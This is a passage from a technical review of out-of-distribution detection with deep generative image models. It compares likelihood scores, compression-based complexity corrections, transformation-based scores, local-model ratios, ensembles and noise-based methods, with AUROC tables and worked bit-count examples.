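Serrà and colleagues began by scoring images from twelve datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Single-color images had the highest likelihoods, followed by Omniglot, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which all have large black areas. Random noise had the lowest likelihoods, below traffic signs and varied small photographs.

These datasets differ in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They took 32-by-32-pixel color images of random noise and replaced each square block of pixels with its average color. Blocks one pixel wide leave the noise unchanged, and a block 32 pixels wide turns the whole image into one color. The log-likelihood rose at each step as the block width grew from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. PixelCNN++ behaved similarly.

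Serrà and colleagues reason that the images differ only in block size, and conclude that complexity plays a major role. But averaging also lowers the contrast, because the mean of n independent values has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single value. The table gives the resulting spread of the pixel values.

| Block width | Blocks per image | Standard deviation (gray levels) |
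|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 74 |
| 2 | 256 | 37 |
| 4 | 64 | 18 |
| 8 | 16 | 9.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 32 | 1 | 2.3 |

By the last step, nearly every image is close to mid-gray. Low variance, which raises the likelihood in Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis, could therefore explain part of the rise, but the first comparison shows that it can't explain all of it. The single-color images and the noise images both draw their values evenly from 0 to 255, so any one pixel varies equally in both sets. Yet the single-color images had the highest average likelihood of the twelve sets, and the noise images had the lowest. The two sets differ in whether neighboring pixels match.

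### File size as a measure of complexity

In theory, the complexity of an image is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but a lossless compressor gives an upper bound. Serrà and colleagues divide the number of bits in the compressed file, |C(x)|, by the number of pixel values, D:

L(x) = |C(x)| / D

They tried PNG, JPEG2000 and the newer FLIF, which almost always made the smallest files. Across all the datasets, file size and log-likelihood had correlations between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. A straight line would account for at least 81% of the variance with the CIFAR-10 models but only about 56% to 61% with the Fashion-MNIST models. The datasets ranged from single colors to pure noise, and such extremes tend to strengthen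 a correlation.

File size alone fails as a detector much as likelihood does. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, file size had an AUROC of 0.077 against the house numbers in SVHN, and Glow's likelihood had 0.083. Against traffic signs, the AUROC was 0.356 for file size and 0.609 for Glow. Traffic signs tend to compress into smaller files than CIFAR-10 images, yet Glow tends to use more bits to encode them. That excess over the file size suggests that the images are unfamiliar.

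### From file size to a likelihood ratio

The score of Serrà and colleagues measures this excess in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

A higher S marks a more likely outlier. The score has no settings to tune apart from the choice of model and compressor.

It is also a likelihood ratio, because every lossless compressor implies a probability distribution. Give each image the probability

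p₀(x) = 2^(−|C(x)|)

By Kraft's inequality, a standard result on codes, these probabilities add up to at most one. Serrà and colleagues treat the compressor as a universal model M₀, meant for images of every kind, and the density model M as a specialist. If an image is equally likely in advance to come from either, Bayes' rule gives

log₂ [P(M₀ | x) / P(M | x)] = log₂ p₀(x) − log₂ p(x) = −|C(x)| − log₂ p(x) = D · S(x)

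Conversely, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) point out in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* that arithmetic coding can use a model's probabilities to compress an image into a file whose size is within two bits of −log₂ p(x). S therefore compares the sizes of two files, one from a compressor built for clothes and one from a general-purpose compressor. The clothes compressor should produce the smaller file for clothes and the larger file for other images, so S should be negative for clothes and positive for outliers.

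Real compressors are too inefficient for zero to work as the threshold. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 3.12 bits per dimension for a PixelCNN trained on that dataset and 4.19 for FLIF. On SVHN, the outlier dataset, the figures were 2.13 and 2.93. The average S is therefore −1.07 on CIFAR-10 and −0.80 on SVHN. The outliers correctly score higher, but both averages are negative, so a user would have to set the threshold from the scores of normal images.

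### A digit and a garment

In the earlier worked example, a model trained on clothes gave code lengths of 2,391 bits for a garment and 1,263 for a digit. A hypothetical compressor that needs 0.2 bits for each background pixel and 7 bits for each foreground pixel would compress the garment to 392 × 0.2 + 392 × 7 ≈ 2,822 bits and the digit to 634 × 0.2 + 150 × 7 ≈ 1,177 bits.

| Image | Model (bits) | Compressed file (bits) | Difference (bits) | S (bits per dimension) |
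|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garment | 2,391 | 2,822 | −431 | −0.55 |
| Digit | 1,263 | 1,177 | +86 | +0.11 |

The digit now looks less normal than the garment. Its emptier background shortens both the model's code and the compressed file, so most of the advantage it gave the digit cancels out.

Next, suppose that a second compressor handles thin strokes badly and needs 12 bits per stroke pixel, including what the edges add to the black pixels around them. The digit's file grows to 1,927 bits and its S falls to −0.85, below the garment's. The correction has failed although the density model is the same. In general, an outlier gets a higher S than a training image only if

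[−log₂ p(outlier)] − [−log₂ p(training image)] > |C(outlier)| − |C(training image)|

Here the model encodes the digit in 1,128 fewer bits than the garment, so the compressor has to save more than 1,128 bits on the digit for the correction to work. The first compressor saves 1,646 bits, and the second saves only 896.

### Results with models trained on photographs

Serrà and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and used FLIF as the compressor. The table gives the AUROCs for some of their outlier datasets. In the last row, the supposed outliers are unseen CIFAR-10 images, so the ideal value is 0.5.

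| Images treated as outliers | Likelihood, Glow | Likelihood, PixelCNN++ | S, Glow | S, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.010 | 0.013 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.599 | 0.931 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.624 | 0.863 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.716 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10, test set | 0.564 | 0.506 | 0.618 | 0.514 |

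The reversals disappear, and most of the other results improve. But the in-distribution scores came from the images the models had trained on. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, object that this makes the figures hard to compare with other studies. The effect is visible in the last row, where Glow's S partly separates the CIFAR-10 test set from the training set, although both contain the same kinds of images. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, use this effect to identify the images a newer model trained on, by dividing the model's prediction error by JPEG file size.

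Serrà and colleagues also report that larger models tend to do better. With PNG as the stated compressor, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.765 for the smallest Glow to 0.783 for the middle one and 0.950 for the largest. The 0.950 is doubtful, because it equals the FLIF result in the table above, and elsewhere they give 0.787 for PNG on this pair. The largest Glow's figures on the other outlier datasets also match the FLIF results, so the jump probably comes from a change of compressor.

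### Results with models trained on clothes

For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, the score reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 against every outlier dataset except MNIST, whichever compressor Serrà and colleagues used. Many of those datasets are an easy test. The researchers copied each gray image into three identical color channels, so a color photograph is unlike anything the clothes models had seen. Digits were the hard case:

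| Model trained on clothes | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.821 | 0.687 | 0.967 |

Serrà and colleagues report no large difference between compressors "except for a few isolated cases", which they leave to future work. But the choice of compressor determines whether the correction works at all for separating digits from clothes, the case that made the background problem well known.

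JPEG2000 encodes an image with wavelets, which suit smooth photographs better than sharp strokes, so it may resemble the second compressor in the example. But this explanation is incomplete, because the score also detected Omniglot's handwritten characters perfectly with JPEG2000. The copied color channels may also matter, since compressors differ in how well they compress such repetition.

One option is to compress each image with several programs and use the smallest file. Serrà and colleagues tried this and saw no clear difference from using FLIF alone, which nearly always produced the smallest file.

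### How far a compressor is from a universal model

The derivation relies on the compressor being a good general model of images. Zhang and colleagues tested this by building a learned compressor from a small autoregressive network, which predicts each pixel only from pixels at most three rows or columns away. They trained it on CIFAR-10, then measured average file sizes, in bits per dimension, on three datasets.

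| Compressor | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 5.87 | 5.68 | 6.62 |
| JPEG2000 | 5.56 | 4.10 | 5.70 |
| FLIF | 4.19 | 2.93 | 4.44 |
| Learned local model | 3.25 | 2.13 | 3.35 |

A compressor that used the same number of extra bits on every image would do no harm, because shifting every score by a constant doesn't change the ranking. FLIF comes fairly close, using 0.94 more bits per dimension than the learned model on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 more on SVHN. PNG uses 2.62 more on CIFAR-10 and 3.55 more on SVHN, and that difference of 0.93 carries over directly into S, making SVHN's house numbers look more normal.

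With these PNG sizes and the PixelCNN figures given earlier, the average S would be −2.75 for CIFAR-10 and −3.55 for SVHN, which is the wrong order. Yet Serrà and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.787 with PNG on this pair, so their file sizes must have been different. PNG leaves several encoding choices to the software, which is another reason results can vary between studies.

Zhang and colleagues also used a local model in place of the compressor for outlier detection, this time training both it and the full PixelCNN on clothes. The full model used 2.78 bits per dimension for clothes and 1.50 for digits, while the local model used 2.89 and 1.49. Subtracting the local model's figures from the full model's gives −0.11 for clothes and +0.01 for digits. That gap is only about 94 bits per image, but it was consistent enough across images to give an AUROC of 1.000.

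This success suggests that a good comparison model should predict local patterns the way the main model does, which a file format designed decades earlier does not. But such a model has to be trained, unlike a file compressor. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) compares the likelihood bounds of a single diffusion model at several noise levels, so it needs neither a compressor nor a second model.

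### When the correction does harm

Subtracting file size can spoil a correct ranking. Schirrmeister and colleagues found this with Glow and PNG. Bomatter and colleagues found it with a flow-matching model, a newer kind of continuous normalizing flow, and PNG. Kim tested a complexity-based score on a residual flow, which builds its reversible function from constrained residual layers. The table gives AUROCs before and after the correction.

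| Study | Training set | Outliers | Likelihood | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schirrmeister and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 |
| Schirrmeister and colleagues | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
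| Bomatter and colleagues | CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| Kim | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 |
| Kim | CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 |
| Kim | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 |
| Kim | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 |

All three studies reproduce the improvement on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but with AUROCs below the original 0.950. Results for CelebA against SVHN conflict, with a corrected AUROC of 0.077 in one study and 0.800 in another. Kim's residual flow is also unusual in ranking clothes above digits without any correction, so that row provides little evidence about whether the method repairs the reversal.

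The last row is the most worrying for images like MNIST. In the earlier example, a model trained on digits needed 3,175 bits for a garment and 663 for a digit, so the garment was correctly ranked as the outlier by 2,512 bits. The correction shrinks this margin because clothes also make larger files than digits. If the garment's file is more than 2,512 bits larger than the digit's, the order reverses. In Kim's test, the order was wrong in about two-thirds of pairs after the correction.

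Users can't tell in advance which case applies if they don't know whether the outliers will be simpler or more complex than the training images. Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute the damage to differences in how Glow and PNG encode the structure common to all images.

### Images that separate file size from likelihood

Serrà and colleagues' correction assumes that file size tracks the part of the likelihood that comes from an image's simplicity. Umapathi and colleagues constructed images that violate this assumption and scored them with a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The single-color images mentioned earlier all compress to almost exactly the same size, but their log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to 0.

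Another test used images made from a short list of random colors, repeated row by row until the frame was full. These images had nearly equal likelihoods, but their compressed lengths ranged from about 250 bits to about 25,000, which is roughly the size of the raw image. The mismatch remained when the length came from JPEG, from FLIF, or from whichever of the three compressors produced the smallest file.

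The score works well in practice on single-color images. Their files are tiny and their negative log-likelihoods are about zero or higher, so S is close to zero or higher, well above the average of −1.07 for CIFAR-10 with FLIF. Serrà and colleagues detected such images perfectly. The repeating patterns are a bigger problem because the compressor alone determines their ranking. Between two images of equal likelihood, a difference of 24,750 bits in file size changes S by about 8 bits per dimension, while the average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was only 0.27.

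The compression-based score held up well in Umapathi and colleagues' comparison on ordinary grayscale datasets. Their own score, based on rotated and mirrored copies, beat the PNG version by an average of about 6% and the version with the smallest file by 2%. It beat the background model by far more. The compressor took 4.7 milliseconds per image, while the background model took 8.0 and also had to be trained.

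### A corrected score that still favors simple images

A high AUROC between two datasets doesn't show that a score has stopped favoring simple images. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) applied a JPEG-based correction to Glow and ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the result. The ranking still ran from simple to complex. Its Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.96 with a ranking by JPEG size (smallest file first), 0.98 with PixelCNN++'s ranking and 0.86 with a diffusion model's. Lu and colleagues conclude that such a correction can shift an outlier detector's decision boundary without removing the bias.

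The last correlation is suspiciously high. Compensating for file size should weaken a score's link with file size, yet 0.96 exceeds the 0.90 they report for PixelCNN++ without any correction. They define JPEG complexity as the negative of the file length and label the corrected score "Glow+JPEG complexity". If the label means a literal sum, the score penalizes complex images a second time. If they did compensate in the right direction, the JPEG sizes may have varied too little to change Glow's ranking of the images much. Either way, the result may not carry over to S with FLIF.

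Still, a correction can fix the comparison between two datasets without changing the order of images within one of them. The bit counts below are invented, except for the digit's, which come from the earlier example.

| Image | Model (bits) | Compressed file (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bag | 1,800 | 2,300 | −500 |
| Shirt | 2,400 | 2,820 | −420 |
| Patterned dress | 3,000 | 3,300 | −300 |
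| Digit | 1,263 | 1,177 | +86 |

By likelihood alone, the digit looks the most normal of the four images, but after the correction it looks the least normal. AUROC rises from 0 to 1 because it only compares garments with digits. The garments stay in the same order, from simple to complex. A threshold of −300 barely accepts the dress, so any slightly more complex garment would be wrongly flagged. An unfamiliar image with the same file size as the bag could take up to 200 more bits to encode under the model than the bag does and still be accepted.

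## What other scores have been tried?

Some scores subtract a second code length, computed with a background model or a file compressor, from the density model's code length. Researchers have also tried to isolate the part of the likelihood that depends on an image's large-scale arrangement, because an empty background should affect that part much less. Other methods measure the disagreement among several models, test the noise that a flow computes from an image, or add noise to images that look unfamiliar. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on clothes, with digits as the outliers.

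| Score | What it needs besides one density model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated and mirrored copies (Umapathi and colleagues) | Nothing | 0.98 |
| Ratio to a model of nearby pixels (Zhang and colleagues) | A second, smaller density model | 1.000 |
| Ensemble score, WAIC (Ren and colleagues' test) | Several more density models | 0.221 |
| Tests on a flow's noise (Bomatter and colleagues) | Held-out normal images | Color images only |
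| Noise scaled by similarity (Kim) | An encoder pretrained on ImageNet photographs | 0.921 |

### Removing layers from PixelCNN++

Umapathi and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ that works at four resolutions. Its outermost layers process the image at 32 by 32 pixels, and each step inward halves the width and height, down to 4 by 4, so the inner layers combine information from distant parts of the image. The standard model stops at 8 by 8. The researchers added the 4 by 4 level to capture more long-range structure.

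They trained this network on CIFAR-10 and then removed layers from the inside out. Removing the innermost layers noticeably affected CIFAR-10 test images but hardly affected SVHN. Removing the 8-by-8 and 16-by-16 layers as well caused much larger drops for both datasets.

Because removing the outermost layers would have left almost no network, the researchers instead cut the shortcut connections, which carry information directly between layers of the same size in the first and second halves of the network. Cutting the 32-by-32 shortcuts did by far the most damage, so the model relies mainly on local patterns for both familiar and unfamiliar images. It also makes some use of long-range structure for the familiar ones.

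The researchers divided each drop by the total for its dataset, so these results show relative importance rather than numbers of bits. They also didn't retrain the network after each removal, so some of the drop may come from giving the remaining layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. The experiment used only color photographs.

### Stirring and shaking

If long-range structure raises the likelihood only of familiar images, a score could disturb that structure and measure how far the likelihood falls. Umapathi and colleagues first tried turning images upside down. A PixelCNN++ trained on the portraits in CelebA gave upside-down faces lower likelihoods than upright ones, but its likelihoods for traffic signs were almost the same in both orientations.

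Their score compares an image x with a rearranged copy x′:

log p_LR(x) = log p(x) − log p(x′)

A high value means that the original arrangement helped the model, which suggests a familiar image.

The copy contains the same pixels, so most of the background's contribution cancels. In the worked example, an image with n foreground pixels at c bits each and background pixels at b bits each takes 784b + n(c − b) bits. If rearranging the image changes only the bits per foreground pixel, from c to c′, the score in bits is

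n(c′ − c)

If rotation raises each fabric pixel from 6 to 6.5 bits but leaves each stroke pixel at 8, the garment scores 196 bits and the digit scores 0, even though the digit has 242 more background pixels. A completely black image also scores 0, because its rotated copies are identical to it.

However, the formula suggests a new bias, opposite to the original one. A sandal has fewer foreground pixels than a coat, so the same rise per pixel gives it a lower score. Items that fill less of the image may therefore look less normal.

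A single transformation can fail on symmetric objects. The digits 0, 1 and 8 look similar upside down, and a 6 becomes a 9. A model trained on SVHN gave similar likelihoods to upright and upside-down house numbers, but lower likelihoods to those rotated by 90 degrees. The researchers therefore combine seven transformations, which they call "stirring": rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a mirror image, and the same three rotations of the mirror image. The final score is the sum of the seven differences.

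Their second method, "shaking", cuts the image into quarters and rearranges them so that none stays in place. There are nine ways to do this, including swapping the top and bottom halves and swapping the left and right halves, so shaking uses nine copies of the image. Each quarter remains intact, which preserves local patterns except along the cuts.

Neither stirring nor shaking requires retraining, but each has to score several copies of an image. Stirring took 14 milliseconds per color image and shaking took 18, compared with 4.7 for the compression-based score. Cutting images into 16 patches generally worked worse than cutting them into halves and quarters, and combining shaking with rotation did not clearly improve results.

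### A filter for very low likelihoods

The difference between two extremely low log-likelihoods is unreliable. Under the model trained on clothes, images of random noise had log-likelihoods many orders of magnitude lower than images of clothes did, and their stirring scores varied far more. Without a safeguard against this, stirring's AUROC for detecting noise fell as low as 0.55 on grayscale data.

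Umapathi and colleagues therefore apply Bishop's rule first. They compute the median log-likelihood of the training images and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that value. They label any image more than three such deviations below the median an outlier, and apply stirring or shaking only to the rest. If the log-likelihoods of normal images followed a bell curve, this filter would wrongly flag about 2% of them.

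A model trained on clothes assigns digits likelihoods that are too high, not too low, so digits pass this filter. The AUROC of 0.98 on this pair must therefore come mostly from stirring. When the model is trained on digits, the filter alone probably rejects most clothes, so good results in that direction are much weaker evidence for stirring.

### Grayscale results and the trouble with letters

The grayscale tests used five training sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten letters), photographs of hand signs, and CLEVR (computer-generated scenes of simple objects). Umapathi and colleagues tested each model against the other four sets, random noise, and images of a single gray level. Over these 30 comparisons, stirring and shaking each improved the average AUROC by about 14% over the plain likelihood.

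Stirring and shaking also helped other kinds of model on grayscale data. Stirring improved Glow's average by about 6% and shaking by 11%. For VAEs, the gains were 8% and 10%, but the VAE scores also used the contrast stretching and pixel correction of Chauhan and colleagues, so stirring and shaking may not account for all of the improvement.

Stirring fell clearly short in only one of the 72 grayscale and color comparisons, where a PixelCNN++ trained on EMNIST letters reached an AUROC of about 0.82 against MNIST digits. Many digits closely resemble letters (0 and O, 1 and I, 2 and Z, 5 and S, 8 and B), and a score based on arrangement can't separate shapes that are arranged in the same way. The letter model also predicted the pixels of digits much more accurately than those of clothes. The compression-based score was similarly weak in the other direction, with an AUROC of about 0.83 for a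 digit model against letters.

Rotation also affects handwriting less than it affects clothes. For models trained on MNIST or EMNIST, the likelihoods of the originals and their stirred copies largely overlapped. The researchers attribute this to handwriting's simple edges and contours, which the model can predict in any orientation. Handwriting already contains vertical, horizontal, slanted and curved strokes, so a rotated stroke still looks locally like many strokes in the training set, and the background stays black.

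In the formula above, c′ is then close to c, so even a normal digit scores near zero, as an unfamiliar image does, and the two become hard to distinguish. The researchers introduced shaking partly for this reason, because moving the quarters of a digit can break its strokes at the cuts, which rotation never does.

### A model limited to nearby pixels

Zhang and colleagues leave the image unchanged and compare the full model with the local model described in the previous section, which predicts each pixel using only earlier pixels within h rows and h columns of it. When h = 3, there are 24 such pixels, 21 in the three rows above and three to the left. The network's first layer reads this window and its later layers process each position separately, so pixels outside the window can't affect the prediction. Images generated by this model are locally consistent but don't depict anything recognizable.

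The researchers assume that the full model p_f is a product of a local part p_l and a non-local part p_nl:

p_f(x) = p_l(x) · p_nl(x) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every image and doesn't affect the ranking, so the ratio p_f(x)/p_l(x) can serve as the non-local score, with low values indicating outliers.

The full model gains little from long-range structure. Compared with the local model, it saves only about 86 of some 2,270 bits per image on clothes and nothing on digits. It also saves nothing on handwritten Japanese characters, which take 2.48 bits per dimension under the full model and 2.44 under the local one.

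The background should also cancel more completely with the local model than with a background model trained on corrupted images. Corruption makes black pixels less predictable, which left up to half a bit per background pixel in Ren and colleagues' ratio. The local model trains on uncorrupted images of clothes, so a black pixel with black neighbors should take few bits under both models in the ratio.

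With clothes as the training set, the full model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.074 against digits and 0.361 against Omniglot characters. The ratio reached 1.000 on both. It also worked well on color photographs, with AUROCs of 0.969 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.949 against CelebA.

The window size h still has to be chosen. Zhang and colleagues measured the local model's code lengths for five sizes. The local model's code length minus the full model's is the average logarithm of the ratio. The last column shows how much higher this average is for clothes than for digits.

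| h | Pixels in the window | Clothes, local model (bits per dimension) | Digits, local model (bits per dimension) | Advantage of clothes (bits per image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.17 | 1.54 | 274 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.93 | 1.48 | 133 |
| 3 | 24 | 2.89 | 1.49 | 94 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.88 | 1.50 | 78 |
| 5 | 60 | 2.88 | 1.51 | 71 |

The researchers used h = 3, but the average advantage is larger with smaller windows. A window of four pixels may still not be better, because it leaves more ordinary texture in the ratio and the scores may vary more from image to image. If the window covered the whole image, the two models would be the same and the ratio would be 1 for every image.

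### Disagreement within an ensemble

Choi and colleagues proposed training several density models from different starting weights. The models should agree on images like their training data and disagree elsewhere. Their score, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion or WAIC, subtracts the variance of the log-likelihoods from their mean:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

They used five models. Their published AUROC for clothes against digits is 0.766, according to Zhang and colleagues. Ren and colleagues got only 0.221 in their own test, which is better than the 0.089 from their single model's likelihood but much worse than guessing.

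The size of the original error helps explain why the correction can fall short. Ren and colleagues' PixelCNN++ gave digits an average lead of about 1,000 bits, or 695 nats, over garments. To cancel that lead, the variance among the models would have to be 695 higher for a digit than for a garment. Their standard deviation on a digit would then be at least 26 nats, or about 3% of the digit's total negative log-likelihood. If all the models predict the black background almost perfectly, nearly all this disagreement has to come from about 150 stroke pixels.

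The units also affect WAIC, because the variance scales with the square of the log-likelihood. In bits per dimension, a standard deviation of 26 nats becomes a variance of about 0.002, while the gap between clothes and digits is 1.28. WAIC calculated in those units would be almost the same as the plain likelihood.

Choi and colleagues were puzzled that WAIC worked. In their experiment with simple Gaussians, WAIC was highest at the center of the distribution, just like the likelihood, even though almost no samples fall there in high dimensions. Yet they found that it detected SVHN well with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10.

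Bomatter and colleagues could not reproduce this success with five flow-matching models. Their AUROC on the same pair was 0.332, and the variances for the two datasets overlapped heavily. They suspect that flow matching produces more stable likelihoods than Glow, so there would be little disagreement for WAIC to detect.

### Testing the noise that a flow produces

In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues published a method that uses the noise vector z that a flow computes from an image, rather than the image's likelihood. If the flow is accurate, normal images produce noise from a standard Gaussian. The dimensions of that distribution are independent and follow the same bell curve, so the 3,072 values computed from a single small color photograph should look like 3,072 independent draws from that curve.

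The density of z is not an adequate test of whether z looks like typical noise, because it depends only on the sum of the squared values. If half the values are 0 and the other half are ±√2, the average square is 1, so z has the same density as typical noise even though its values don't follow a bell curve. Sorting typical noise from its lowest value to its highest also leaves the density unchanged, but it creates an obvious pattern.

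The method uses one test for each kind of problem. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted values z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎ with the standard bell curve, whose cumulative distribution is Φ:

S_AD = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))], summed over i = 1, …, D

A high value means the mean, spread or shape is wrong. The second test measures how strongly each frequency is present in z and divides the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. The result should be about 1 for independent Gaussian noise, and repeating patterns raise it.

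To combine the tests, the researchers convert each result to its rank among held-out normal images and take the higher rank, so an image looks abnormal if it fails either test. They can set the threshold from normal images alone, with a mathematical bound on false alarms. The bound is loose. With 5,000 held-out images and 95% confidence, it allows the true false-alarm rate to exceed the target by nearly 15 percentage points. In their CIFAR-10 test, the actual rate stayed close to the target.

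The Signal in the Noise method needs neither outliers nor a pretrained encoder. It was compared with other scores on three sets of color photographs, with PNG used for the complexity correction.

| Training set | Outliers | Likelihood | Complexity correction | WAIC | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
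| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

This score beats the complexity correction on every pair, although the correction used PNG, a weak compressor, and FLIF might have narrowed the gap. Most usefully, it works whether the outliers are simpler or more complex than the training images. Its AUROC of 0.671 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA still means many errors.

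Bomatter and colleagues found that when a photograph had a large area of constant background, the area remained visible in z, and the Anderson–Darling test flagged it. This also happened with normal CIFAR-10 images. They suspect the design of their network is responsible. They did not test images like MNIST, but the failure is a concern for such images.

This flaw could help when a flow is trained on clothes and tested on digits. The flow might leave traces of the black background in every z, and digits would then look abnormal because they have more of it. But the method would again be responding to the amount of background, and emptier garments such as sandals might trigger false alarms. If the flow is trained on digits instead, clothes could look more normal than they should because they have less background.

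*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also from 2026, tests batches of images from MNIST itself. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a density model built from sums and products that can give exact probabilities for groups of pixels as well as whole images. The test averages many of these probabilities over a batch and compares the averages with the values expected under the model.

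The experiments used models trained on one digit class at a time, with pure black-and-white images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the method detected 99.7% of batches of ten outliers but only 41.9% of single outliers. At the full 28 by 28 pixels, it wrongly flagged 82.3% of normal batches of 1,000 images, because small errors in the model became detectable in such large batches.

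### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim's method (February 2026) keeps the flow's likelihood as the score but changes the image before scoring it. A preliminary experiment used Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, with SVHN images as the outliers, and added Gaussian noise only to the SVHN images. The AUROC approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 2.6 gray levels.

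A little noise has a large effect on an empty background because noise takes many more bits to encode than uniform black. Even a perfect model needs at least 3.4 bits per pixel on average to encode Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.6 gray levels. In the worked example, the digit's 634 black pixels would go from 63 bits to more than 2,150. With its other pixels included, the digit would then have a much lower likelihood than an unchanged garment, which takes 2,391 bits in total.

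In practice, nobody knows which images to disturb. The full method therefore uses ResNet-152, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, to estimate how familiar each image is:

1. Compute a feature vector for every training image with the pretrained network and store it, after capping unusually high values.
2. Compute the feature vector of the test image and find its highest cosine similarity λ with any stored vector.
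3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 · (1 − λ) to the test image.
4. Score the noisy image with the flow and flag it if the likelihood is low.

An image with λ = 0.95 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one with λ = 0.90 gets twice as much.

Kim tested the method on clothes and digits with a residual flow and with Glow.

| Score, clothes against digits | Residual flow | Glow |
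|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.880 | 0.736 |
| Likelihood ratio with a background model | 0.972 | 0.962 |
| Likelihood of the noisy image | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Likelihood of the noise alone | 0.944 | 0.942 |

Neither flow reversed the ranking in the first place, so these results don't show that the method can correct a reversal on this pair. The older likelihood ratio also did better with both flows. When the datasets were swapped, so that digits were the training set, the new method reached 1.000 with both flows, while the ratio got 0.087 with the residual flow and 0.988 with Glow.

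Similarity without a flow had an AUROC of 0.945 for clothes against digits, so the flow mostly reproduces the encoder's ranking, and the choice of encoder matters. The AUROC with the residual flow was 0.964 using ResNet-50, 0.862 using ResNet-101 and 0.921 using ResNet-152.

To check whether the flow contributes anything, Kim replaced the similarities with random numbers that separated normal images from outliers only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. The training set was SVHN, and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or CelebA. The full method scored between 0.78 and 0.82, so the flow did add information. But the plain likelihood scored at least 0.995 on all three pairs, so adding noise made detection much worse when the similarities were unreliable.

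Corrupted digits were harder to detect. Trained on MNIST, the method reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on 11 of 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and added lines. It did much worse when the digits were only moved or reshaped, with 0.62 for rotation, 0.70 for shearing, 0.70 for shifting and 0.77 for scaling. Similarity alone gave nearly the same results, so the pretrained encoder detected rotated digits about as poorly as the flow did.

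## Does the same distortion appear in other kinds of data?

Few kinds of data have a plain black background, but many have parts that a model can predict easily. Smooth areas, common letters, repeats and flat signals can all raise the likelihood that the model assigns to unfamiliar data. But in most tables of measurements, low likelihood identifies outliers well.

### Color photographs

Backgrounds in CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't share a single pixel value. The nearest equivalent is a smooth area, such as a clear sky or a painted wall, where each pixel nearly matches its neighbors.

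Ren and colleagues trained a larger PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 than on images of clothes, with 160 filters per layer instead of 32 and ten logistic curves per pixel instead of one. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 3.20 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.15 on SVHN's house numbers, a difference of about 3,200 bits per image over 3,072 color values. The AUROC for detecting SVHN images as outliers was 0.095.

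Pixel-by-pixel maps of the log-likelihood for the highest-scoring CIFAR-10 images show that background areas contributed most. The maps help explain why some CIFAR-10 images outscore others, but they don't include any house numbers, so they are weaker evidence about the reversal than the maps of digits and clothes.

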